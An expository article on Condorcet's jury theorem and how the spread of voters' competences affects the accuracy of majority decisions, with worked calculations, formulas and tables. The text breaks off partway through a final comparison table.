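# How the range of voters' competence affects the accuracy of majority decisions

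## Voters who are right more often than chance

Groups often have to settle questions that have a right answer, such as whether a defendant committed the crime, whether a scan shows a tumour, or whether the price of gold will rise tomorrow. A common method is to vote and follow the majority. Since the eighteenth century, mathematicians have worked out how often the majority is right, given how often the individual voters are. Their results are called jury theorems, though most people who use them work outside the courts. Political theorists use them in arguments about democracy, and computer scientists use them to explain why combining several mediocre classifiers can produce a good one.

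The simplest model assumes that every voter is equally likely to be right. Real groups are mixed, and a panel that ranges from near-guessers to near-experts may or may not be as accurate as one whose members are all middling. The equal case comes first because the calculation for mixed groups builds on it.

### A panel of three

Suppose three people face two options, one of them correct. Each picks the correct option with probability 0.6. That probability is the voter's *competence*. Suppose also that one person's mistake makes nobody else's mistake more or less likely, a condition known as *independence*. It allows the probabilities to multiply. The panel is right whenever at least two members are right, which can happen in four ways:

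- all three are right: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216
- only the third is wrong: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144
- only the second is wrong: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.144
- only the first is wrong: 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144

The total, 0.648, is the panel's *majority accuracy*, the probability that more than half of the votes go to the correct option. It is almost five percentage points higher than any single member's accuracy, even though the members have learned nothing from one another. The panel is more likely to overrule a lone member who is wrong (probability 0.432) than a lone member who is right (0.288).

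Listing cases gets tedious quickly. With *n* voters of equal competence *p*, and *n* odd, the probability that exactly *k* of them are right is the number of ways to choose those *k* people, times *p* for each right vote and 1 − *p* for each wrong one. Majority accuracy adds this up over every *k* that makes a majority:

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

For five voters at 0.6 the sum has three terms (three, four or five right) and comes to 0.683.

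### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the central result in 1785, in an essay on applying probability to majority decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it in modern form. If all voters have the same competence, above one half, and vote independently, majority accuracy rises and tends to 1 as the number of voters, always odd, increases.

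When each voter's competence is below one half, larger groups are less accurate, and their accuracy tends to 0 as they grow. A group with competence 0.4 is wrong exactly as often as a group of the same size with competence 0.6 is right, so a majority vote among three people with competence 0.4 is right with probability only 0.352. When competence is exactly one half, group size does not affect accuracy.

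The formula gives these values for majority accuracy:

| Voters | *p* = 0.51 | *p* = 0.55 | *p* = 0.60 | *p* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.550 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.515 | 0.575 | 0.648 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 0.519 | 0.593 | 0.683 | 0.896 |
| 11 | 0.527 | 0.633 | 0.753 | 0.966 |
| 25 | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.846 | 0.997 |
| 101 | 0.580 | 0.844 | 0.979 | above 0.999 |
| 1,001 | 0.737 | 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

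Popular accounts of the theorem tend to emphasize how quickly majority accuracy rises with the number of voters. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) points out that a majority of thirteen voters with competence 0.8 is already right more than 99% of the time, but 0.8 is a generous assumption. At the competence in the first column, a majority of a thousand voters is still wrong on about one question in four.

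The limit follows from the law of large numbers. Each vote is like the toss of a coin weighted towards the correct answer. As the number of voters grows, the share of correct votes settles near *p*, and if *p* is above one half, the share eventually has almost no chance of falling below one half. The number of voters needed depends on how large the gap between *p* and one half is relative to the standard deviation of the share. With 101 voters at 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.049, so one half lies about two standard deviations below the expected share. With 1,001 voters at 0.51, the standard deviation is only 0.016, but the gap is just 0.01, so the majority is still wrong fairly often.

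That argument covers only the limit and doesn't rule out a dip in accuracy as the group grows. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof that no dip occurs, by considering what happens when two voters join an odd-sized group. The newcomers can change the result only if the existing majority is a single vote and both vote against it. The panel of three at 0.6 is wrong by one vote with probability 0.288, and two newcomers are both correct with probability 0.36, so they correct a wrong decision with probability 0.1037. The panel is right by one vote with probability 0.432, and two newcomers are both mistaken with probability 0.16, so they overturn a right decision with probability 0.0691. The difference, 0.0346, is the increase from 0.648 to 0.683 in the table.

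For any odd group of *n* = 2*m* + 1 voters the same reasoning gives

$$P_{n+2}-P_n=\binom{n}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^{m+1}\,(2p-1)$$

Every factor on the right is positive except possibly the last, which has the same sign as *p* − ½. The formula therefore covers both the rise when *p* is above one half and the fall when it is below. It also gives a convenient way to calculate the table, by starting from *p* and adding each successive change.

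### Ties, and why the groups are odd

An even-sized group can tie, leaving no majority. Authors usually avoid this by assuming an odd number of voters. Berend and Sapir, in *Monotonicity in Condorcet Jury Theorem*, instead break ties with a coin toss. They show that increasing a randomly chosen committee from an odd size to the next even one does not improve its accuracy. When all voters are equally competent, any committee is equivalent to a randomly chosen one, so adding a fourth voter to three who are each right with probability 0.6 leaves accuracy at 0.648 if the fourth is also right with probability 0.6.

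Adding a fourth voter who is as competent as the other three does not make the decision more accurate, because one extra vote can at most turn a one-vote lead into a tie, which is decided by a coin toss. The extra vote is as likely to cancel a correct lead as a wrong one. Correct one-vote leads are more common, but the fourth voter is proportionally less likely to vote against them. The correct decisions lost to the coin toss are therefore balanced, on average, by those gained.

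A simulation needs a rule for ties before it is run. If the code counts a tie as a failure, four voters who are each right with probability 0.6 reach a correct decision with probability 0.475, and a graph of accuracy against group size zigzags because only even-sized groups can tie.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Besides equal competence and independence, the result requires exactly two options, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. This excludes questions of pure taste. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) offers a way to include them by defining "correct" as whatever an infinitely large population would choose by majority vote. The mathematics then holds, but the group's vote becomes an estimate of that population's majority opinion.

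Independence is hard to achieve because voters who rely on the same misleading evidence make the same mistakes, even if they never communicate.

The usual list of assumptions, including the one in Grofman and colleagues, also includes even prior odds, meaning that before anyone votes, each option is equally likely to be correct. The prior odds don't affect the figure of 0.648, provided voters do equally well whichever option is correct, but they do affect whether following the majority is a good idea. Suppose past experience gives option A a 90 per cent chance of being correct, and all three voters, each with a competence of 0.6, choose B. Each vote for B multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so three votes multiply them by about 3.4. The odds against B were 9 to 1, so A is still more likely to be correct, by more than two and a half to one, even though the vote was unanimous.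 Shteingart and colleagues prove that when the prior odds are even and voters are equally competent, no other way of using the votes makes fewer errors than a simple majority.

Finally, voters have to vote for what they believe, which they may not do even when they all want the right outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a juror on a panel of nine who believes the defendant is guilty. She reasons that her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four, and that in that case four competent colleagues believe the defendant is innocent, so perhaps she should acquit. If all nine reason like this, they acquit a defendant whom they all think guilty. Under the assumptions above, though, her reasoning is mistaken. Four votes on each side from equally competent people cancel out, which leaves the odds even and her own opinion as the only thing to go on. If she minds both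 kinds of mistake equally, she should vote as she believes. Tactical voting becomes a concern when, for example, the prior odds favor one verdict or a wrong conviction does more harm than a wrong acquittal.

### What a competence of 0.6 means

A voter is either right or wrong on any one question, so a competence of 0.6 most naturally means that the voter picks the correct option 60 per cent of the time over many questions of a certain kind. Shapley and Grofman accordingly define competence for "choices of this kind" and suggest measuring it from the voter's track record, for example on multiple-choice exams or daily forecasts of the gold price. Where there is no record, they suggest combining voters' ratings of one another, which is a weaker basis for measuring competence.

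The words "of a certain kind" matter a great deal in that definition because the same person has different competences over different classes of question. Jurors may be right in most trials and still be wrong in most trials where a witness lies convincingly. Dietrich and Spiekermann give a more extreme example in *Jury Theorems*, in which an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on the security footage. In trials like that, a juror who pays attention will nearly always convict. Competence over a broad class of questions is an average over the narrower classes inside it. Someone who scores 0.65 on nine questions in ten and 0.15 on the misleading tenth has an overall competence of 0.6, the same as someone who scores 0.6 on everything. A single fixed probability doesn't distinguish these two people, and anyone who uses one in a model should be able to name the class of questions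 it describes.

### From one competence to a range

Of these assumptions, equal competence is the obvious one to drop first. Shapley and Grofman call it "highly unrealistic", and it is hard to think of a committee for which it would be true. It is also the easiest to drop, because one needs only a separate probability for each voter, and the probabilities can still be multiplied. Dropping independence is harder because one has to specify how the voters' errors are related, and there are endless possibilities.

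When voters differ in competence, both of the theorem's conclusions can fail, even if every voter is right more often than chance. First, adding voters can make the majority less accurate. In Berend and Sapir's example, three voters who are each right with probability 0.9 reach a correct majority decision with probability 0.972, but adding two voters at 0.6 lowers this to 0.943. Second, accuracy may not approach certainty as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that if each new voter is weaker than the last and competence falls towards one half fast enough, a huge group may be no better than a coin toss. If every voter's competence is at least some fixed level above one half, accuracy does approach certainty, though it may still fall at times as voters are added.

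Modellers seldom know each voter's competence in practice, so they choose a *competence interval*, a lowest and a highest competence, and assume that each voter's falls somewhere inside it, usually with every value equally likely. The standard interval is 0.5 to 1. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, two economists who did much of the early work on voters of unequal competence, used it in the 1980s when they simulated groups of three to nine people to find out which voting rule is most often the best, and others kept using it. Berend and Sapir (2002) write in *Expert Rule Versus Majority Rule Under Partial Information, II* that it "looks like a natural guess" for someone who knows nothing about the distribution except that people do better by thinking than by tossing a coin.

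There is a reasonable argument for setting the lower end of the range at one half. People who found out that they were wrong more often than right could reverse their answers, and Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that competence below one half is unstable. This argument applies only if people do find out. The upper end is 1, the largest value a probability can take.

A modeller who knows only that people beat a coin toss assumes far more by spreading their competences evenly from 0.5 to 1. That spread makes the average, or *mean competence*, 0.75, but a group in which everyone has competence 0.51 also beats a coin toss. For eleven equal voters, the table gives a majority accuracy of 0.527 when competence is 0.51 and 0.966 when it is 0.75. Berend and Sapir concede that results for this one distribution may seem too narrow, and they extend theirs to a family of distributions, ranging from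 groups who barely beat a coin toss to groups who are almost always right.

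## Calculating majority accuracy for a group whose competences are known

The binomial formula works for equally competent voters because every way of getting *k* right votes out of *n* is equally likely. When competences differ, combinations with the same number of right votes can have different probabilities. Listing every combination, as for the panel of three, takes 32 lines for five voters and more than a billion for thirty. A quicker method adds the voters one at a time and tracks only the probability of each possible number of right votes so far.

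### Adding one voter at a time

Take five voters with competences 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A list like this, covering every member of one particular group, is the group's *competence profile*. Let *q*(*k*) be the probability that exactly *k* of the voters counted so far are right. Before the count starts, *q*(0) is 1. When a voter with competence *p* joins, there are two ways to end up with *k* right votes. Either *k* voters were right already and the newcomer is wrong, or *k* − 1 were right and the newcomer is right too. Hence

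$$q_{\text{new}}(k)=q(k)\,(1-p)+q(k-1)\,p$$

where *q*(−1) counts as zero. Applying this five times gives:

| Voter just added | 0 right | 1 right | 2 right | 3 right | 4 right | 5 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | | | |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | | | |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.21 | | |
| 0.8 | 0.012 | 0.106 | 0.320 | 0.394 | 0.168 | |
| 0.9 | 0.0012 | 0.0214 | 0.1274 | 0.3274 | 0.3714 | 0.1512 |

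The 0.44 in the third row, for instance, is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7. Majority accuracy is 0.850, the sum of the last three entries in the bottom row. If all five voters had competence 0.7, the mean for this group, majority accuracy would be 0.837.

The earlier rows also give the majority accuracy of the first three voters alone, 0.44 + 0.21 = 0.65, and the probability that the first four tie, 0.320. A fifth vote changes the result only when the other four split evenly, so each extra percentage point of competence in the fifth voter adds 0.32 of a percentage point to the group's accuracy. A modeller who is unsure of one member's competence can use this to calculate how much that uncertainty affects the group's accuracy.

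Statisticians call the distribution in the bottom row a Poisson binomial distribution, after Siméon Denis Poisson, who studied independent trials with unequal probabilities. Hong (2011), in *On Computing the Distribution Function for the Sum of Independent and Non-identical ...*, traces the recursion to a 1984 paper by Barlow and Heidtmann on machines that keep running as long as enough of their parts do. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of voters, but the calculation is rarely too slow. In Hong's timings, a thousand voters took at most a twentieth of a second and 15,000 took about eight seconds.

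Hong's program needed about four gigabytes of memory for the largest groups, but a program that keeps only the latest row needs almost none. If it overwrites that row in place, it has to work from the highest *k* downwards, or it will use entries it has already changed. A different recursion uses the ratios *p*/(1 − *p*), which grow without limit as *p* approaches 1. It broke down in most of Hong's tests and is a poor choice for competences that may lie anywhere up to 1.

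When a group is almost never wrong, adding up the probabilities of the losing vote counts is a safer way to calculate its chance of error than subtracting its accuracy from 1, which loses digits to rounding. Even some exact methods have large relative errors when the probability is very small. *Exactly computing the tail of the Poisson-Binomial Distribution* (2020) gives a fast method that avoids them.

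### The normal approximation

A formula that fits on one line is often accurate enough. Write μ for the expected number of right votes, which is the sum of the competences, and σ for the standard deviation of that number. Under independence, σ² is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the voters. For an odd number of voters,

$$P_n\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-n/2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The usual half-vote correction is already in the formula, since *n*/2 lies midway between the largest losing count and the smallest winning one.

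In the five-voter example, μ is 3.5 and σ² is 0.95, so the approximation gives Φ(1.026), or 0.848. For five voters who each have a competence of 0.7, it gives 0.835. Both are within a quarter of a percentage point of the exact values, which is surprisingly close for such small groups.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) gives an upper limit of 0.7915/σ on the error. If every voter has competence 0.7, it takes about 30,000 voters to bring that limit below one percentage point. Hong measured the actual errors for six patterns of unequal probabilities. With 100 voters, the errors summed over every possible count totaled between 0.006 and 0.09, so the error at the majority threshold alone can't have been larger than that. The errors were largest for the patterns that made the count strongly skewed.

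The approximation is poor at estimating how often a very good group fails. Five voters at 0.9 are wrong with probability 0.0086, but the approximation gives 0.0014, about a sixth of the true figure. It can also be misleading for small groups whose mean competence is close to one half. Because the exact calculation takes so little computation, there is little reason to approximate unless the group is large and the calculation has to run many times. For that case, with more than 2,000 voters, Hong recommends a version that corrects for skewness.

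### Why spread usually helps

The approximation also suggests why the mixed group of five did better than the equal one. Both groups expect 3.5 right votes and need three. They differ in how much the number of right votes varies, and Tang and Tang give the variance in a form that separates the mean competence, $\bar p$, from the spread around it:

$$\sigma^2=n\bar p(1-\bar p)-ns^2$$

where *s*² is the average squared distance of the members' competences from the mean. The first term is the variance for an equal group, here 1.05. The second is 5 × 0.02, or 0.10. Spreading competences out while holding the mean fixed always lowers the variance, and when the expected count is above the majority line, a less variable count is usually less likely to fall below it. If two voters at 0.7 become one at 0.5 and one at 0.9, the first vote gets slightly less predictable (its variance goes from 0.21 to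 0.25), but the second gets far more predictable (from 0.21 to 0.09).

Spreading five voters' competences from 0.7 each to a range of 0.5 to 0.9 raises majority accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, the same gain as raising all five from 0.70 to 0.71.

Majority accuracy depends on the shape of the distribution of competence as well as its variance. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a distribution-free generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, derive an exact test for whether moving two members' competences further apart, while keeping their average the same, makes the majority more accurate. The change lowers the chance that both are right and the chance that both are wrong by the same amount, so the two members cancel each other out more often and leave the decision to the rest of the group. This makes the majority more accurate if the rest are more likely to be right by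 one vote than wrong by one vote, and less accurate if the opposite holds.

Two such moves turn the equal group of five into the mixed one. Moving two members from 0.7 to 0.6 and 0.8 lowers the chance that both are right by 0.01. The other three split two to one for the right answer with probability 0.441 and two to one against it with probability 0.189, so the gain is 0.01 × (0.441 − 0.189), or 0.0025. Moving two more members from 0.7 to 0.5 and 0.9 lowers the chance that both are right by 0.04, and the gain, calculated the same way, is 0.0106. The two gains together raise the group's accuracy from 0.837 to 0.850.

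When every member's competence lies between 0.5 and 1, moving two members' competences further apart while keeping their mean fixed never lowers majority accuracy, whatever the size of the group. This follows from a result about machines with redundant parts that Boland and Proschan (1983) proved in *The Reliability of K Out of N Systems*.

### Hoeffding's inequality

When some members may be below one half, the mean has to be high enough. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, proved that if a range of counts contains the expected count, the probability of landing in that range is lowest when all the individual probabilities are equal. (The range must leave out at least one possible count, or the probability is always 1.)

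Kanazawa (1998), in *A brief note on a further refinement of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, applied this to voting by taking the range from a bare majority up to *n*. That range contains the expected count if $n\bar p$ is at least (*n* + 1)/2. So an unequal group is more accurate than an equal group of the same size and mean whenever

$$\bar p\ \ge\ \frac12+\frac1{2n}$$

In other words, the expected number of right votes must be at least a bare majority. The lowest mean competence that meets this condition is 0.667 for three voters, 0.6 for five, 0.545 for eleven and 0.505 for 101. The mean in the five-voter example is 0.7, well above the minimum. Kanazawa also cites Philip Boland's 1989 result that, under essentially the same condition, the majority is more accurate than the group's average member.

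Hoeffding's result compares an unequal group with an equal one. Gleser (1975), in a paper also titled *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, extended the comparison to two unequal groups. If averaging competences within one profile produces the other, the more spread-out profile is at least as accurate, provided the expected number of right votes exceeds a bare majority by at least one. For five voters, this requires a mean competence of at least 0.8. Boland and Proschan's result doesn't require this margin, but it requires every voter's competence to be at least one half.

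A spread of competences can still raise majority accuracy when their mean is below Hoeffding's threshold, but the theorem does not guarantee it. *A (mainly epistemic) case for multiple-vote majority rule* (Bradley and Thompson, 2011) gives the profile (0.3, 0.6, 0.9), which has a majority accuracy of 0.666, compared with 0.648 for three voters at 0.6. Another profile with the same mean of 0.6, (1, 0.4, 0.4), reaches only 0.640.

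### When the mean is close to one half

When mean competence is closer to one half, majority accuracy can be below one half while the mean is above it, or the reverse. Owen and colleagues give the profile (1, 0.28, 0.28), whose mean competence is 0.52. The first member is always right, so the majority is wrong only if the other two are both wrong, which happens with probability 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.5184. Majority accuracy is therefore 0.4816, whereas three voters with competence 0.52 each would reach 0.530. Swapping each member's probabilities of being right and wrong gives (0, 0.72, 0.72), with a mean of 0.48 and a majority accuracy of 0.5184.

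The average is misleading here because a member who is certain to be right still has only one vote. The first member of (1, 0.28, 0.28) raises the mean considerably but can't outvote the other two. The expected number of right votes is 1.56, just over half of the three votes, but the most likely number is one. The normal approximation ignores this skew and gives an accuracy of 0.538, when the true accuracy is below one half.

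Owen and colleagues prove that in any odd-sized group of three or more, however competence is distributed among its members, the majority is more accurate than a coin toss if mean competence is above 0.529 and less accurate if it is below 0.471.

### The best and worst profiles for a given mean

Hoeffding showed that the most and least accurate profiles need at most three different competences, namely 0, 1 and a single value in between. Owen and colleagues then worked out these profiles for majority rule.

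To make the majority as accurate as possible with a fixed total of competence, one should waste none of it on votes the majority doesn't need. If the total is at least (*n* + 1)/2, a bare majority of members can have competence 1, and the group is never wrong. If the total is a little smaller, down to about *n*/2 − 0.2, the best arrangement gives (*n* − 1)/2 members nothing and shares the total equally among the rest. The group is then right only if all of the rest are right, which has probability

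$$\left(\frac{2n\bar p}{n+1}\right)^{(n+1)/2}$$

When the total is below about *n*/2 − 0.4, sharing it equally among everyone is best. In the narrow gap between the two cases, the number of members who share the total changes step by step. These cut-offs come from calculations for particular group sizes, and the general pattern is a conjecture.

When the mean competence is slightly above one half, the least accurate group has (*n* − 1)/2 members who are always right, and the others share the remaining competence equally, as in the profile (1, 0.28, 0.28). When the mean is high enough, the least accurate group is the one whose members are all equally competent. This change occurs at a mean of 0.625 for three voters and about 0.577 for five, so Hoeffding's thresholds of 0.667 and 0.6 are slightly stricter than necessary.

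For five voters, these profiles give the following limits on majority accuracy. The last column adds the restriction that nobody's competence is below 0.5. Under that restriction, a group of equally competent members is always the least accurate, and the most accurate group has as many members as possible at 1 and as many of the others as possible at 0.5.

| Mean competence | Lowest possible | Equal voters | Highest possible | Highest with nobody below 0.5 |
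|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.421 | 0.500 | 0.579 | 0.500 |
| 0.52 | 0.488 | 0.537 | 0.651 | 0.538 |
| 0.55 | 0.578 | 0.593 | 0.770 | 0.594 |
| 0.60 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 1 | 0.688 |
| 0.70 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 0.75 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 1 | 0.938 |

The mean competence of a group of five largely determines its majority accuracy if every competence lies in the standard interval, from 0.5 to 1, but is a poor guide to it otherwise. At a mean of 0.75, the midpoint of that interval, varying the individual competences within the interval changes the group's accuracy by no more than about four percentage points.

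### Large groups

The distribution of competence matters less as the group grows. Owen and colleagues prove that, whatever the distribution, majority accuracy tends to 1 if mean competence stays fixed above one half, and to 0 if it stays fixed below one half. They prove this by considering the worst profile for the given mean. In a large enough group, that is the profile in which all voters are equally competent, so the result follows from Condorcet's theorem. At a mean of 0.52, for example, Hoeffding's condition holds from 25 voters upwards, so in groups of that size no unequal profile can be less accurate than the equal one, as (1, 0.28, 0.28) is in a group of three.

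If the mean competence is exactly one half, making the group larger doesn't help. Suppose that in a group of 101, fifty members are always wrong and the other 51 are each right with probability 101/102. The mean is one half, and the majority is right only if all 51 are right, which has probability 0.605. If instead fifty members are always right and the other 51 are each right with probability 1/102, the majority's accuracy is 0.395. As the group grows, these extremes tend to *e*^(−1/2), about 0.61, and 1 − *e*^(−1/2), about 0.39, and every accuracy in between is possible. The accuracy can differ from one half only if some members have competence below one half, because otherwise a mean of one half requires every member's competence to be exactly one half.

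Accuracy still tends to 1 if the mean competence sinks towards one half as voters join, as long as the gap between the mean and one half, multiplied by the square root of the number of voters *n*, grows without limit. In *More, better or different?*, Arrhenius and Markström (2024) state this result, which is due to Daniel Berend and Jacob Paroush. The expected number of correct votes exceeds *n*/2 by *n* times the gap, and the standard deviation is at most half the square root of *n*, so the expected number rises ever more standard deviations above *n*/2.

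The same theorem in Arrhenius and Markström mistakenly omits Hoeffding's condition. As stated there, any group with a mean competence above one half is at least as accurate as a group of the same size whose members all have that mean competence. The profile (1, 0.28, 0.28) is a counterexample, with an accuracy of 0.482 against 0.530 for the equal group. The inequality holds once *n* is at least 1/(2$\bar p$ − 1), which is Hoeffding's condition rearranged. The omission hardly matters for an electorate, but it does for a small committee whose members are on average only slightly better than chance.

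### Holding the mean fixed

Kanazawa took the advantage of unequal groups as support for diversity of opinion and dissent. Arrhenius and Markström disagree, and their argument is stronger. An unequal group can have the same mean competence as an equal one only if some of its members are better than that mean, and its advantage comes from those members. Arrhenius and Markström compare three voters at 0.7 with the profile (1, 1, 0.1), which has the same mean but is never wrong, because the first two members are always right and form a majority. The third member contributes nothing to that success. The mathematics also doesn't involve diversity in the ordinary sense of people who see a question from different sides. It compares groups that differ only in how often each member is right, and assumes independent errors in both.

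The comparison also doesn't show how adding weak voters affects accuracy, because it holds the mean competence and the group size fixed, while adding weak voters lowers the mean and enlarges the group. In Berend and Sapir's example, accuracy falls when two voters at 0.6 join three at 0.9. The five are still more accurate than five equal voters with the same mean of 0.78, by 0.943 to 0.926, as Hoeffding's inequality requires.

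Feld and Grofman point out in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members* that adding less competent voters can also make a group more accurate. If two voters with competence 0.65 join a single voter with competence 0.7, majority accuracy rises from 0.7 to 0.741, even though mean competence falls.

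## Drawing competences from a uniform interval

*Optimality of the Expert Rule Under Partial Information* (Berend and Sapir, 2001) treats competence as random because the distribution of competence in the population may be partly known even when the competences of the members drawn from it are not.

If that information amounts to a competence interval from *a* to *b*, the usual simulation runs as follows:

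1. For each of *n* voters, draw a competence from the interval, with every value equally likely and no draw affecting another.
2. For each voter, draw a second number between 0 and 1, and count the vote as right if this number is below the voter's competence.
3. Record whether more than half of the votes are right.
4. Start again with new competences, many thousands of times, and work out how often the majority was right.

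The first step makes a *separate draw* of competence for each voter. The last step estimates *average accuracy*, which is majority accuracy averaged over all the groups that could have been drawn. The binomial formula for equal voters gives this number exactly, so the simulation isn't needed to find it.

### Why only the midpoint counts

A voter's competence is drawn uniformly from the interval 0.5 to 1. Before the competence is known, the probability that the voter is right is the average competence, 0.75. For a general interval from *a* to *b*, this average is the midpoint, *m* = (*a* + *b*)/2.

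It remains to show that the votes are still independent when the competences are unknown. Pick any *k* of the *n* voters and ask how likely it is that exactly these *k* are right. If the competences were known, the answer would be a product with one factor for each voter, *p* for those who are right and 1 − *p* for those who are wrong. Since they are unknown, the product has to be averaged over the draws. With separate draws, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so

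$$E\Big[\prod_{\text{right}}p_i\prod_{\text{wrong}}(1-p_i)\Big]=m^{k}(1-m)^{n-k}$$

The right-hand side is the probability of the same result when every voter has competence *m*. The equality holds for every pattern of right and wrong votes, so average accuracy equals the majority accuracy of *n* voters who all have the midpoint competence.

The same result holds for coins drawn from a bag. Suppose half the coins in a large bag are fair and half have heads on both sides. Someone who repeatedly draws a coin at random, tosses it once and puts it back will get a series of results that looks exactly like one from a single coin weighted to land heads 75% of the time. To detect that the coins differ, they would have to toss the same coin more than once.

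For five voters, the majority's average accuracy is 0.896 whether competences are drawn from the interval 0.5 to 1, 0.6 to 0.9 or 0.7 to 0.8, the same as when every voter has competence 0.75. The width of the interval does not affect this average.

The proof uses only the mean of the distribution, so the distribution doesn't have to be uniform. In the family of distributions that Berend and Sapir study, competence has density 2α(2*x* − 1)^(α−1) between one half and 1, and its mean is (2α + 1)/(2α + 2). At α = 1 this is the uniform distribution. At α = 0.25 most voters are barely better than a coin toss and a few are very good. The mean is then 0.6, so majority decisions by five such voters have an average accuracy of 0.683, the same as for five voters who each have competence 0.6.

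If voters have different intervals, each voter's own midpoint replaces *m*. For example, if two senior members' competences are drawn from 0.8 to 1 and a junior member's from 0.5 to 0.7, the group's average accuracy is 0.918, the same as for a group with fixed competences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6.

Grofman and colleagues report an earlier, related result by Feld and Grofman. If competence is distributed symmetrically, a version of Condorcet's theorem holds with the mean competence in place of the common one. Symmetry isn't needed when each voter's competence is drawn separately, and it doesn't guarantee that the substitution is exact for one fixed group. For example, the earlier profile of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 is symmetric about 0.7 but more accurate than five voters at 0.7.

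The proof requires each voter's competence to be drawn independently. If a single draw sets every voter's competence on a question, the average of the product no longer equals the product of the averages, and the interval's midpoint alone doesn't determine the majority's accuracy.

### A check against published simulations

In *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) ran simulations of conference reviewing that can serve as a test. Most of their settings include chairs who weight the reviewers' votes, but they also ran every setting without chairs, using a simple majority and breaking ties at random. They drew the competences separately and ran each setting 100,000 times, which keeps the standard error of each estimate below 0.002.

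They drew voters' competences from three distributions between 0.501 and 0.999: a uniform distribution, the upper half of a normal distribution centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an exponential distribution in which low competences are the most common. The table compares the results for each distribution with the binomial formula evaluated at its mean.

| Distribution | | 1 voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 7 voters | 9 voters |
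|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | simulated | 0.750 | 0.843 | 0.897 | 0.929 | 0.950 |
| | formula, mean 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.844 | 0.896 | 0.929 | 0.951 |
| Normal, truncated | simulated | 0.581 | 0.621 | 0.647 | 0.673 | 0.693 |
| | formula, mean 0.5804 | 0.580 | 0.620 | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.691 |
| Exponential, truncated | simulated | 0.672 | 0.750 | 0.797 | 0.834 | 0.862 |
| | formula, mean 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.748 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.863 |

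Every simulated value is within 0.002 of the formula's. The results for even-sized groups also fit. With uniform competences, Abramowitz and colleagues found an accuracy of 0.843 for four voters and 0.897 for six, the same as for three and five voters respectively, as expected when a coin toss settles ties.

The paper's appendix tests more directly whether spread matters, because some of its settings have nearly the same mean but very different spreads. When competences were drawn uniformly from 0.4 to 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.173, a majority of five voters was right with probability 0.836. A normal distribution centred on 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gave 0.838. The formula gives 0.837 when all five voters have competence 0.7. Spread also makes little difference when the interval reaches far below one half. For five voters drawn from 0.1 to 1, the simulation gave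 0.591, and the formula at 0.55 gives 0.593.

Other settings in the same appendix could mislead a reader about the effect of spread. For five voters whose competences come from a normal distribution centred on 0.9 and cut off at 0 and 1, accuracy fell from 0.983 to 0.777 when the standard deviation rose from 0.1 to 0.4. This drop comes entirely from a lower mean competence. Cutting off the wider distribution removes far more from its upper side than from its lower side, so the mean, which equals the accuracy of a single voter, was about 0.66 instead of 0.87. Five equal voters at 0.658 would also be right with probability 0.777. The mean should be recalculated after truncation, because the parameter labelled "mean" in the code is no longer the mean of the distribution.

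### What the width does change

The average accuracy is taken over all the groups that could be drawn. Any particular group may be more or less accurate than this average. How much accuracy varies between groups depends on the width of the interval.

A uniform draw from *a* to *b* has variance (*b* − *a*)²/12. A group's mean competence is the sum of *n* separate draws divided by *n*. The variances of separate draws add up, and dividing a sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*², so

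$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{n^{2}}\cdot n\cdot\frac{(b-a)^2}{12}=\frac{(b-a)^2}{12n}$$

When five voters' competences are drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 1, their mean competence has a variance of 0.25/60 and a standard deviation of about 0.065. Roughly two panels in three will therefore have a mean competence between 0.685 and 0.815.

A panel of five drawn from this interval could by chance have the competences (0.5, 0.6, 0.65, 0.75, 0.9), with a mean of 0.68 and a majority accuracy of 0.820. Another could have the mirror image of this profile about 0.75, which is (1, 0.9, 0.85, 0.75, 0.6), with a mean of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.970. Moving every competence proportionally towards 0.75 until both profiles fit between 0.7 and 0.8 raises the weaker panel's accuracy to 0.882 and lowers the stronger panel's to 0.911. The gap between them shrinks from fifteen percentage points to about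 three.

The three intervals with midpoint 0.75 compare as follows for five voters. The two standard deviations measure how much mean competence and majority accuracy vary across drawn groups.

| Interval | Average accuracy | Standard deviation of mean competence | Standard deviation of majority accuracy | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.896 | 0.065 | 0.071 | 0.500 | 1 |
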